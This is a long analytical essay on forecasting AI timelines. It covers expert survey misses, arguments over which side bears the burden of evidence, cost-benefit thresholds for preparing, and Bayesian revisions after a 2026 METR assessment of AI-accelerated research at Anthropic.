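In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered the latest AI Impacts survey. Todd reports that their median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054, or 29 years away. OpenAI announced a solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, 21 months after the survey.

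A median of 2054 still allows some chance of a much earlier date. If the chance of success were the same every year, a median wait of 29 years would give about a 4% chance of success within 21 months, and a median wait of five years would give about 22%. The result is roughly five times as likely on the second forecast as on the first. That is substantial evidence for the shorter forecast from one question, but AI Impacts asks about many tasks, so we should expect a few large misses by chance.

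LEAP's experts appeared to do much better. In August and September 2025, their median forecast was a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. That wording is easier to satisfy because it includes help, and the experts had seen nine more months of progress. But if the yearly chance is constant, 60% by 2040 means only about 6% in the first year, so they also thought it unlikely to happen as early as it did. Todd thought so too, giving it a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

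Todd says he was wrong partly because he expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new insight. Others had made the same assumption more forcefully. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to predict the breakthrough, and Todd reports that the AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago computer scientists said AI solving Millennium problems would be a sign that it was time to worry about superintelligence. He objects to people who now say that nobody ever doubted AI would do this. Recorded forecasts make it harder to revise what people once expected, and that is a good reason to value the 2054 figure even though it was so wrong.

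### From short-run misses to long-run dates

Correcting long-run forecasts by the size of short-run errors isn't a usable method, because the result depends almost entirely on which error the forecaster picks. In August 2025, Todd expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97% in 2030, but AI reached 94% in 13 months. Progress that he thought would take more than four years took about one. Dividing the LEAP experts' 24-year wait for AGI by the same factor would move their forecast from 2050 to about 2032. Dividing it by the factor from the Millennium problems, about 17, would move the forecast to 2027.

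The choice of questions makes this worse. A computer can check answers on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, and AI has improved fastest at tasks that can be checked this way. LEAP's AGI definition covers every mainly non-physical occupation, including those in which feedback is slow and judgement matters. The short-run misses are strong evidence against late dates for automated coding or mathematics, weaker evidence against late dates for AGI, and weaker still against late dates for milestones that need robots.

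A better test is whether a group's long-run forecast fits its own short-run forecast. LEAP's experts expected the 80% time horizon to grow from 1.5 hours in April 2026 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which means doubling about every seven months. But their median date for reaching eight hours was 2030. Eight hours is only 1.2 doublings above 3.4, so that date implies a slowdown to one doubling about every two and a half to three years. The superforecasters' date of 2028 implies a milder slowdown.

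Growth could slow that sharply if, for example, computing budgets stopped growing. The panel's medians for two separate questions also may not match any one person's view. But METR's trend shows no sign of such a slowdown, and a forecaster who wants to rely on the experts' long-run dates should look for a reason to expect one. Todd describes a mistake he used to make that could produce this pattern in the forecasts. He thought a test score that had risen from 2% to 4% would later rise from 10% to 12%, when steady progress would double it again, from 10% to 20%.

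The experts have also revised their long-run views less than their misses might suggest. In LEAP, they rate AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, with electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Such small changes would make sense if the experts had already expected fast progress, but their short-run forecasts show that most hadn't. However, the scale measures effects on society, which have so far been about what they predicted.

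Nobody has a track record on questions that take decades to settle. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2030, and a 20.5% chance that he would by 2050. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* says that nobody had evaluated superforecasters over such long periods. Four years later, LEAP's superforecasters gave the equivalent of a 40% chance of AGI by 2047, using a different definition. That is a large change for a group whose main qualification is accuracy, although 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* notes that the earlier forecasts came before ChatGPT.

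### Who answers, and when to defer

People closer to the leading AI companies expect faster progress. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of Anthropic's staff and 39% of American adults expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Both groups were judging the same event, so they disagree about it. It is less clear whether they disagree about jobs. More than half the staff, but only 5% of American workers, expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by 2030. They could both be right, because they were judging different jobs, and writing software is easier to automate than nursing.

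The same divide exists among researchers. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading companies. Company staff have seen unreleased models and know how much AI helps with their work. They also tend to own shares in their employer, and people who expect AI to matter enormously are more likely to take such a job. Their better forecasting record over the past 18 months suggests that their knowledge has outweighed those biases on short-run questions about AI's abilities, but it doesn't show the same for long-run questions about the economy.

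Karnofsky compares asking AI researchers about transformative AI to asking solar or oil companies to forecast climate change. The researchers have some of the relevant knowledge, but forecasting is a different skill, and no established field studies this question. Grace also concedes that the answers to her own surveys are rough estimates. She adds that policymakers have to guess about the future anyway, and that many informed guesses are often better than the unstated guess of whoever is in charge.

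That is a reasonable case for deferring when a forecaster has no better evidence. Someone who hasn't studied the subject would do well to start with LEAP's whole distribution, including its 20% chance by 2039, instead of the date in a headline or a chief executive's interview. She should defer less to an older survey. The 2047 median, for example, dates from October 2023, before reasoning models and the proofs of 2026.

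She should also defer less to a survey when a measured trend contradicts it and the respondents haven't said why they expect the trend to break. For automated coding, which companies measure directly, surveys add little to the data. They are more useful for law, medicine and physical work, where there are few trends to extend and practitioners know about obstacles that an AI researcher might miss.

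## Deciding which side owes the evidence

Asking LEAP's experts why they expect METR's trend to slow puts the burden of evidence on them. They could reply that people who predict AGI within a few years are making an extraordinary claim and should supply the evidence. Each side in the debate about AI timelines often says the other has the burden of evidence, and people can mean three different things by that.

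### Three meanings of the burden

In a debate, the burden of proof decides who loses if nobody presents any evidence. A prosecutor who presents no evidence loses the case, even if the defendant is probably guilty. The rule helps to organise an argument, but it doesn't give a forecaster a probability. She still has to choose one for 2035, even if neither side has any evidence.

People also use the phrase to mean that a claim has a low prior and therefore needs strong evidence to become probable.

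Finally, the burden of proof can mean how probable something must be before someone should start preparing for it. The decision to prepare depends on the consequences of preparing or waiting as well as on the evidence, so a government can sensibly prepare for something it doesn't expect to happen.

Much of the dispute comes from people moving between these meanings. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that reasonable people should see at least a 1% chance of superintelligence within five years, and that the stakes make even this worth worrying about. A commenter on *The basic argument for AI safety*, which makes the same argument, replied that the prior for any single decade is "way less than 1%" and that there is little or no evidence to raise it. This doesn't settle how low the probability must be before preparing stops being worthwhile. The first essay's 1% isn't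 derived from evidence either. If some safety research would be worth its cost even at 0.1%, both sides could agree to fund it while still disagreeing about when superintelligence will arrive.

The commenter's prior is also less neutral than it sounds. Davidson used base rates to estimate a 0.3% to 8% chance of AGI within a decade. Superintelligence is harder to reach than AGI, but someone whose prior is far below 1% still has to explain why.

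### Why proponents might owe it

Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, gives the basic case for what he calls default scepticism: crazy things rarely happen, and proponents of near-term superintelligence predict that the largest and fastest transformation in history will happen within a few years.

In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Karnofsky tried to work out what could justify this reaction, which he had shared. He suggests that when a claim sounds too wild, some simple way of looking at it usually makes it very unlikely. If a founder says her startup will be the next Google, the simple view is that almost no startup becomes Google. She may be right, but she has to explain what makes hers different.

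The simple view that troubled Karnofsky most was an objection to his claim that this century had a 15% to 30% chance of being the most important in history. If humanity's future is about as long as its past, there are between 1,000 and 100,000 centuries, and only one can be the most important. Karnofsky replied that this century is already unusual, since the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history. He also considered a 10% chance that people will launch a lasting galaxy-wide civilisation in the next 10,000 years, which gives each century about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being when it happens.

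Raising a prior of 1 in 1,000 to 15% takes a likelihood ratio of about 180, while raising a prior of 1 in 100,000 to 15% takes almost 18,000. The burden of evidence therefore depends heavily on which simple view the sceptic chooses. Karnofsky accepts that some burden remains but distrusts rules that would dismiss every claim of this kind. Some people presumably do live in the most important century, and such a rule would reliably lead them to conclude that they don't. This is a good objection to ignoring evidence, but it doesn't show that the prior should be high.

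Sceptics also cite the record of failed predictions. The science writer Philip Ball makes this point in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026) and adds that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on AI. Véliz (2026), in *The Future Doesn’t Get Predicted — It Gets Produced*, calls the record of predicting disruptive technology "abysmal". She advises readers to ask what data support a prediction and who benefits if people believe it.

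These are sensible questions, but sceptical predictions have failed too. Williams mentions that in 2022 a group of superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI achieved one in July 2025. A poor record on both sides is a reason to spread probability over more dates, but it doesn't by itself favour late ones.

How much a failed prediction should count depends on how confident it was. In *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, the blogger Scott Alexander imagines a doctor who warns a patient that 100 mg of an experimental drug might be unsafe, then gives the same warning about 250 mg and 500 mg. The patient survives all three doses, stops listening, and dies after taking 1,000 mg. The doctor had only said that each dose might be dangerous, so the earlier warnings weren't failed predictions.

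The same reasoning applies to AGI. Suppose a reader considers a forecaster and a sceptic equally likely to be right, and the sceptic gives AGI a 0.1% chance of arriving each year. If the forecaster gave it 5% each year, five years without AGI should lower the reader's confidence in the forecaster from 50% to 44%. If the forecaster gave it 60% each year, that confidence should fall to 1%. The failure of Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 is therefore good evidence against trusting his dates, but weak evidence against people who only thought 2025 was possible.

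### Slow adoption as the default

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a more developed case for a sceptical default in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed society enormously but took decades to do so. They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, developing useful products and adopting those products, and argue that each has its own speed limits.

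*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* argues that AI's effects will be slow even if its abilities keep advancing quickly, and calls its approach a "historically grounded default". As evidence, it says that almost a year after reasoning models became available in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day. It also dismisses the comparison that Sarma and colleagues drew from ChatGPT's first 100 million users. ChatGPT reached that number in two months, which is enough time for curious people to try a product but not to reorganise their work around it.

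Use of reasoning models later rose dramatically, once GPT-5 began choosing the right model automatically, so a product change removed much of the apparent barrier among users. Narayanan and Kapoor's examples involving institutions are better. Air traffic control, for instance, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks are obvious.

Slow adoption is a strong reason to expect transformative AI to arrive later than the systems that could bring it about. It is a much weaker reason to expect a delay in a Superhuman AI Researcher, which a single company could build and use without waiting for hospitals, courts or airlines. Alexander accepts much of this argument and still expects AGI fairly soon. In *My AI Opinions*, he gives a median of 2034 for AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and an even chance that it will take less than ten more years to do half of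 them in practice. He bases the delay partly on personal computers, which took about 20 years to spread to most jobs after becoming invaluable for them.

Critics doubt that the comparison with past technologies will last. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that a transformation can be gradual and still differ in kind from earlier ones. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will start improving itself within two to ten years, and that the resulting systems will overcome the limits Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Narayanan told O'Reilly that even self-improvement would fit the historical pattern, because the main obstacles lie outside the AI. But the guide concedes in a footnote that the whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves self-improvement.

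Narayanan and Kapoor also say that opposing worldviews can each seem almost tautological to the people who hold them. This helps explain why each side expects the other to provide evidence first. People who see electricity as the natural comparison for AI think the claim that needs defending is rapid change, while people who expect AI to automate its own development think it is delay.

### Whether anyone must know how to build it

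The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi sets a much higher standard. In a video clip, she says it is "completely baseless" to claim that AI will probably be smarter than people by 2030. She argues that such claims assume machines will soon build machines smarter than we are, but that nobody can specify the operations this would take. If people could, they would have built such machines already. She concludes that there is no rational basis for concern.

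In *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, Häggström (2026) replies that the argument would rule out concern about any future technology, because its only premise about superintelligence is that it doesn't exist yet. It would also rule out ordinary forecasts of economic growth, which depend on inventions that nobody has made yet. On 11 September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine", and Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next day. By Hattiangadi's standard, Einstein and Szilard would have had no rational basis for their August 1939 letter warning President Roosevelt about atomic weapons.

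Häggström is right that the argument fails as stated. It fits AI particularly badly because developers don't specify the operations a model uses to write a proof, which the model learns during training. But his historical example doesn't show how probable superintelligence is, because it comes from a technology that worked. People also lacked a recipe for teleportation, and they still don't have one. Not knowing how to build something is a reason to consider it less probable than something engineers build every year, such as a chip factory.

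He also notices that Hattiangadi's conclusion is ambiguous. It could be a claim about the prior, that the probability is insignificant, or a claim about action, that people should ignore the possibility whatever its probability. Ignorance about the method could support a fairly low prior, but it can't show that a risk is safe to ignore.

### Why sceptics might owe it

*The tables have turned on AI sceptics* puts the burden of proof on people with very long timelines because their forecasts require a growing trend to slow sharply. Its main example is revenue. People who pay for AI and use it every day are less likely to be mistaken about its value than investors, who may be caught up in a bubble.

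A commenter on the essay objected that AI could earn a great deal without being general, and that nobody should extend a trend without explaining what causes it. A driver who presses the accelerator doesn't keep gaining speed forever. The revenue trend has to end. OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning about $100 billion a year by July 2026, and if that tripled every year, it would exceed the output of the world economy in less than seven years.

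Everyone should accept that the trend will break at some point, so predicting a break supports a forecast of late AGI only if the break comes before the milestone. A sceptic needs a cause that will act early enough, such as the slowdown in the growth of computing power that OpenAI's budget projections imply from about 2028. A proponent needs a reason to think the causes of growth will last until the milestone, and Kokotajlo's rule for extending trends gives only a rough idea of how long they might last.

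The position that counts as bold has also changed. Toner (2025) recalls in *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* that arguing for human-level AI in the first half of this century used to take strong evidence. One post from 2016 took 8,500 words to defend a chance of more than 10% by 2036. At the time, "short" timelines meant 10 or 20 years, and opponents saw no sign of very advanced AI in the next 30. Forethought's example of a long timeline today is a median of 2045 for full automation of remote work, given by Epoch AI co-founder Ege Erdil.

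Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, thinks the old debate made sense. People who expected no advanced AI for 30 years could reasonably say preparing was a waste of time. That is harder to say when the median forecast is 20 years, since preparations such as international agreements might take decades.

The shift has happened among people who follow AI closely, but not everywhere. A reader of Toner's essay described a room of computational physicists who laughed when someone asked whether AI might soon replace them. In that room, a forecast of 2045 would still have needed a long defence. In a debate, then, the burden of proof depends on the audience. A forecaster who has already used expert surveys as evidence should also avoid counting the same change of opinion twice by raising her prior.

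### Two kinds of "no change"

Both sides can claim to assume that things will go on as they are. A sceptic may mean that AI's abilities will stay roughly the same, while a proponent may mean that they will keep growing at the same rate. This table starts from a time horizon of 16 hours in March 2026 and assumes, for illustration, that the horizon had doubled from eight hours over the previous seven months.

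| What stays the same | Horizon in March 2028 |
| --- | --- |
| The horizon | 16 hours |
| The number of hours gained each month | 43 hours |
| The doubling time | 172 hours |
| The rate at which doublings get shorter, at 10% each | about 380 hours |

Each row is a forecast that holds some quantity constant, and the results differ by a factor of about 24. Assuming no change therefore doesn't determine a forecast until someone says which quantity stays constant. The forecasts in the first two rows would have been badly wrong for most of the period since 2019, so a roughly constant doubling time is the better default for METR's tasks. Anyone who expects growth to stall, or each doubling to take less time than the last, needs to give a reason.

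Economic growth has the same ambiguity. The world economy has grown by a few per cent a year for about two centuries, and Karnofsky thinks that AI able to automate science might raise that to 100% or more. He agrees that the steady record is a reason to doubt dates up to 2036. But over thousands of years the growth rate has mostly risen, and one model that extends the rise predicts explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. Karnofsky uses this result to show that explosive growth needn't be a break with history. He doesn't treat it as a forecast, partly because the model fits the industrial revolution poorly.

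Steady growth in AI's abilities may eventually be incompatible with steady growth in the economy. If AI could do nearly all work cheaply, it would be surprising if output kept growing at 3% a year. A forecaster who expects such AI this century has to say which trend will end, and calling one of them the default doesn't help her choose.

### Separating direction from speed

Williams tries to be fair to both sides with what he calls responsible AI scepticism. Responsible sceptics doubt three predictions that often come as a package, each of which predicts the direction of a change as well as its speed and scale. But they don't dismiss current systems as fancy auto-complete, confidently predict that progress is about to hit a wall, or assume that machines could never do what brains do.

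| Subject | Direction | Speed and scale in dispute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI research | AI does more of the work of building AI | It does most of it within a few years, and progress accelerates dramatically |
| Intelligence | AI surpasses people at more tasks | It soon far exceeds the best people at virtually every cognitive task |
| Society | AI changes how people live and work | It compresses perhaps a century of technological progress into a decade |

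Williams is sympathetic to the doubts about speed and scale, but he thinks none of the arguments for them is decisive. He also argues that the strongest arguments don't dispute the direction, and that this matters a great deal. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* takes a similar position on self-improvement. It calls the most extreme scenarios highly improbable but says it is credible that AI could change quickly enough to affect safety.

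After the proofs and coding results of 2026, anyone who denies the general direction owes an explanation. But the direction is the same whether a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in 2028 or 2070, so being right about it does little to support a proponent's particular date. METR has measured how quickly AI improves at coding, but no comparable measurements support the claim about a century of progress in a decade.

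### When a small probability is enough

A decision to prepare doesn't have to wait for agreement about speed. Suppose preparing costs C, whether or not advanced AI arrives early, and averts a loss of L if it does. With p as the probability of early arrival, preparing is worth it on average when

p × L > C, or p > C/L

For example, a government could spend $1 billion on research and emergency plans that would avert $50 billion of damage if advanced AI arrived by 2030. The plans are worth buying if the chance of that is above 1/50, or 2%. If officials estimate a 5% chance, the plans avert $2.5 billion of damage on average, which is more than they cost. The same officials can also bet, without contradicting themselves, that advanced AI won't arrive by 2030, because they estimate a 95% chance that the plans will turn out to have been unnecessary.

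L includes only the loss that preparing would avert. If the plans have only a one in five chance of working, L falls to $10 billion and the threshold rises to 10%. A 5% chance would then be too low to justify preparing.

Preparing can also do harm when AI doesn't arrive early. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. If H is that harm, the condition becomes

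p > (C + H)/(L + H)

With the original $1 billion and $50 billion figures, a harm (H) of $10 billion raises the threshold from 2% to 18%. The same 5% probability can therefore justify research and emergency plans but not a ban. People who agree on the probability may still disagree about policy because they estimate H differently.

The formula is less helpful when L is enormous. Häggström points out that people have usually learned from technological failures, but might not get a second chance after building a misaligned superintelligence. If L includes human extinction, C/L is so small that almost any probability exceeds it. The decision then depends mainly on whether the preparation would work and what harm it might do, and proponents owe evidence on both. Karnofsky notes that many people have claimed huge stakes for their causes, and that most of them must have been wrong.

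Some sceptics would rather wait for a mature field of experts to reach a consensus. In his essay on expert opinion, Karnofsky sympathises with their unease but answers that such a field could take decades to develop. He adds that if the hypothesis is wrong, taking it seriously is a good way to attract critics who could show why.

A government can wait for better evidence before starting a measure that takes a month, but it has to start on a treaty that takes ten years while the evidence is still poor. Ord, whose median is 2038, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that broad uncertainty doesn't entitle anyone to pick the most convenient date. He wants governments to hedge against early AI and also to begin building institutions and treaties that may need many years. Officials who see a 5% chance of AI by 2030 think it will probably arrive later, when those slower efforts would have had time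 to work.

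## Revising a long-timeline estimate after recent progress

An official who sees a 5% chance of advanced AI by 2030 and a sceptic whose median is 2060 will both have to revise their estimates as results come in. Bayes' rule gives the size of the revision if the forecaster can say how probable the result was under each view she takes seriously.

### One revision, worked through

Suppose a forecaster with long timelines thinks AI progress over the next few years could be fast, medium or slow. She sees an 80% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) by the end of 2030 if progress is fast, 40% if it is medium, and 5% if it is slow. She then learns that time horizons doubled at least once every four months over the past year. The likelihood column gives her estimate of how probable that result was in each case.

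| Progress | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Revised probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast | 20% | 0.6 | 0.12 | 46% |
| Medium | 30% | 0.3 | 0.09 | 35% |
| Slow | 50% | 0.1 | 0.05 | 19% |

She gets the last column by dividing each product by their total, 0.26. Her estimated chance of a SAR by the end of 2030 rises from about 31% to 52%.

Two weeks later another company releases a model that falls on the same trend line. After a year of four-month doublings, she should have expected the next model to land near the line whichever possibility is true. So for each possibility she needs the probability of the second result given both that possibility and the first result, just as each step in a multi-step argument needs a probability given the steps before it. If those probabilities are 0.9, 0.85 and 0.75, she ends up at 49%, 34% and 17%, and her chance of a SAR by the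 end of 2030 rises by only about two points, to 54%. If she instead multiplied by the same likelihoods she used for the first result, she would get 69%, 26% and 5%, and her chance of a SAR would wrongly jump to 66%.

A result with different causes would deserve more weight. If AI also began to do well at work that nobody can check quickly, she would have learned something she did not already know from the coding trend.

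### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic led many forecasters to revise their estimates in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the method. METR spent eleven weeks on the work with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

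The main published measurement is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, it got a ratio of 1.4. METR suggests this figure may be lower because the earlier scores for Anthropic's models were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

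METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but thought other factors had probably contributed to the initial speed-up in late 2025. It also saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI), Mowshowitz (2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. The bottleneck finding matters most for the future, and the redaction makes it one of the hardest for outsiders to check.

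Even the published measurement depends partly on Anthropic's private data. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at released models could still argue that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos, with no lasting change in its rate. The scores of unreleased models make that argument hard to defend.

### Using evidence that nobody outside can inspect

Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence, saying it did not want confidential details to help its competitors move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose where they depended on redacted material. METR adds that much of this material has several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations are unsure how to combine it.

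An outside forecaster who can see METR's verdict but not the data behind it should ask how much more probable that verdict is if AI is doubling the pace of progress than if it isn't. Suppose METR, judging the data well, would reach this verdict 60% of the time in the first case and 6% in the second. The likelihood ratio is then 10. But METR might have reached the same verdict either way, for example because all of Anthropic's internal measurements share a flaw. The next table shows how much that possibility weakens the evidence.

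| Chance that METR would reach the same verdict either way | Likelihood ratio |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 10 |
| 5% | 5.8 |
| 10% | 4.2 |
| 25% | 2.4 |

A fairly small doubt about the verdict makes it much weaker evidence, however strong the hidden data are. The forecaster then has to decide which row is closest.

METR's record is a reason to choose one near the top. In May, METR (2026) wrote that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. The November assessment came with METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), in which METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Chan and Huamani (2026) explain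 in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR also takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

Anthropic had a motive to look fast because it was about to sell shares to the public, but its earlier statements make exaggeration less likely. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. In it, the company gave a central estimate of just under two and thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but said that exceeding two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. A company trying to impress investors would be unlikely to choose the more modest wording for the public.

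A likelihood ratio of 4 or 5 for the claim of a doubling seems reasonable on this evidence, though a forecaster who distrusts Anthropic's measurements could defend a ratio of 2. She shouldn't revise again based on guesses about the redacted pages. If Anthropic publishes them, she should replace the verdict with the data in her calculation, since using both would count the same evidence twice.

### The AI Futures Project changes its dates

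Lifland and colleagues responded within a week. They attributed about 80% of METR's doubling to AI and estimated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. They calculated that this was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, the probability of a speed-up this large by November had been under 4% in Kokotajlo's version of their model, which was the most aggressive. Kokotajlo had also given a 50% chance of a SAR before 2029. Now all of the post's forecasters expected one in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development, and gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

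In one method, they ran the old model many times and kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7 in November 2026. Among those runs, the median date for a SAR was February 2027. This applies Bayes' rule by simulation, since the runs that agree with the observation make up the model's revised forecast. When they also required a speed-up by a factor of 1.2 in May, the dates moved later.

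The filter is weak because it keeps only a few unusual runs and assumes that the model is sound. Suppose a forecaster was 90% confident in the model, which gave a speed-up this large a 4% chance, and put the other 10% on an alternative that gave it a 30% chance. After the observation, the weights are 0.9 × 0.04 for the model and 0.1 × 0.3 for the alternative, so her confidence in the model drops to about 55%. The group looked for what had gone wrong but came to no strong conclusions. Its simpler extrapolations, which don't rely on the whole model, gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028 and are a better basis for the revision than February 2027.

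The group's dates had moved in both directions before. Longterm Wiki, a reference site, keeps a copy of a January 2026 post in which Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead responded to news articles about their revisions since *AI 2027*. It describes the changes as gradual. In 2025 their models' dates moved several years later, mostly because the group corrected its equations and assumptions. The 2026 revisions moved the dates earlier, and were based more on new data. Between January and August, Kokotajlo and Lifland each brought forward their median for the Automated Coder by about two years, and Kokotajlo and colleagues had made most of that change by April.

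Other forecasters changed direction too. After GPT-5 came out in August 2025, Greenblatt decided that AGI before 2029 had become substantially less likely. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt went into 2026 expecting AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. METR's estimate was well above that range.

### What Cotra, Patel and Davidson concluded

Cotra revised her forecasts twice in 2026. In January she gave an 80% chance that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be below about 40 hours. By March she guessed that it would exceed 100 hours. She gave little weight to the exact time horizon estimated for Claude Opus 4.6 and relied more on its results on individual tasks. METR had 19 software tasks that it thought would take people over eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

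She also began to doubt that time horizons would mean the same thing for longer tasks. A one-hour debugging job is hard to divide among several people, but a project that takes years usually consists of smaller pieces. If AI agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks and keep good records, teams of them might make progress on projects of any size. Cotra thought this probably wouldn't fully work, because people on a long project benefit from understanding the whole project.

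In November, Cotra (2026) estimated how much extra research labour lay behind METR's estimate. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* treats overall progress as coming from training compute and better algorithms. If the two used to contribute equally and only algorithms have sped up, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Better algorithms in turn depend on labour and on computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, tripling the pace takes 3², or nine, times the labour. Cotra's initial range is four to nine times, which she raises to about ten because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner.

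Sanders used this square-root rule to argue that partial automation wouldn't change much, but here it suggests that automation is far from partial. Anthropic's staff informally reported a twelvefold gain, which Cotra found surprisingly close to her tenfold estimate. But she derived her estimate from METR's doubling, so it can't confirm the doubling, and METR has warned about self-reported gains before. If the pace is 1.3 times the old one, the same method gives a labour increase of only about 2.6 times, before any allowance for harder ideas. Cotra works at METR but had not seen the redacted evidence. She called the report the most important update about AI risk in a couple of years, and noted that naive extrapolation pointed to superintelligence within one year.

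Patel's change was larger. In Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he said he expected slow economic effects because it is hard to get humanlike labour out of language models. Early in 2026 he would still have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He cites METR's report and Anthropic's figure that Claude led more than 26% of the company's research work in August, up from under 1% in February.

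Patel's main argument is an analogy with the year's results in mathematics. AI is good at well-defined problems but has shown little sign of inventing new fields. Patel thinks this weakness matters less for AI research, where companies mainly want to know whether a new training method works and can find out by measuring. One critic replied that choosing a good measure is most of the difficulty. Patel (2026) answers in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* by pointing to a model's error in predicting text it has not seen, which researchers can measure precisely and has guided much past progress. He also concedes that AI is still worse than people at almost everything.

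The analogy is strongest for making training cheaper and weaker for deciding what to measure next. METR's staff tested AI-designed evaluations and found none of them useful. Patel could be right about the pace of algorithmic improvement and still expect AI that outperforms experts in every field too soon.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) revised strongly toward the view that AI will automate AI research sooner than he had thought. He considered separately whether automated research will keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence, even on a fixed stock of chips. After breaking this feedback loop into three stages, he revised only moderately toward that conclusion.

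| Stage | Davidson's revision |
| --- | --- |
| Better AI supplies more research labour | Much stronger than he thought |
| More labour raises total research effort | Stronger, but a shortage of computing power could still limit it later |
| More research effort produces better AI | A little stronger |

The second stage is the main source of doubt. A doubling driven mostly by labour rules out the strongest form of some economists' argument that extra labour would achieve little without extra computing power. It doesn't rule out a limit that appears only after labour has grown much further, which Davidson always found more plausible. Some algorithms may also work only at larger scales of training. He concludes that the acceleration may or may not sustain itself, and that automating research would make progress two to three times as fast even if it doesn't.

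Someone who doubts that AI caused the recent speed-up still has to revise their estimate. If the same research effort produced faster progress, research was more productive than expected, which strengthens the third stage.

Lifland's group, Cotra, Patel and Davidson all published within nine days of METR's report and all relied on it. Their agreement is useful for understanding what the report implies, but a forecaster who has already revised an estimate because of the report should not revise it again for each of them.

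### The case for moving less

Ege Erdil, a former Epoch AI researcher who now works at Google DeepMind, still expects a much longer wait. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025), he gave a median of about 20 years for full automation of remote work. He argued that trends in the economy, technology and computing power did not robustly support a date within ten years. He also argued that forecasts of early dates relied on an unlikely "software-only singularity", in which AI improves AI research many times over while the supply of chips and real-world data stays roughly fixed. On the Dwarkesh Podcast the same month, he stressed that by full automation he meant literally everything people can do remotely. His colleague Tamay Besiroglu, who was more optimistic, put the date only about five years earlier.

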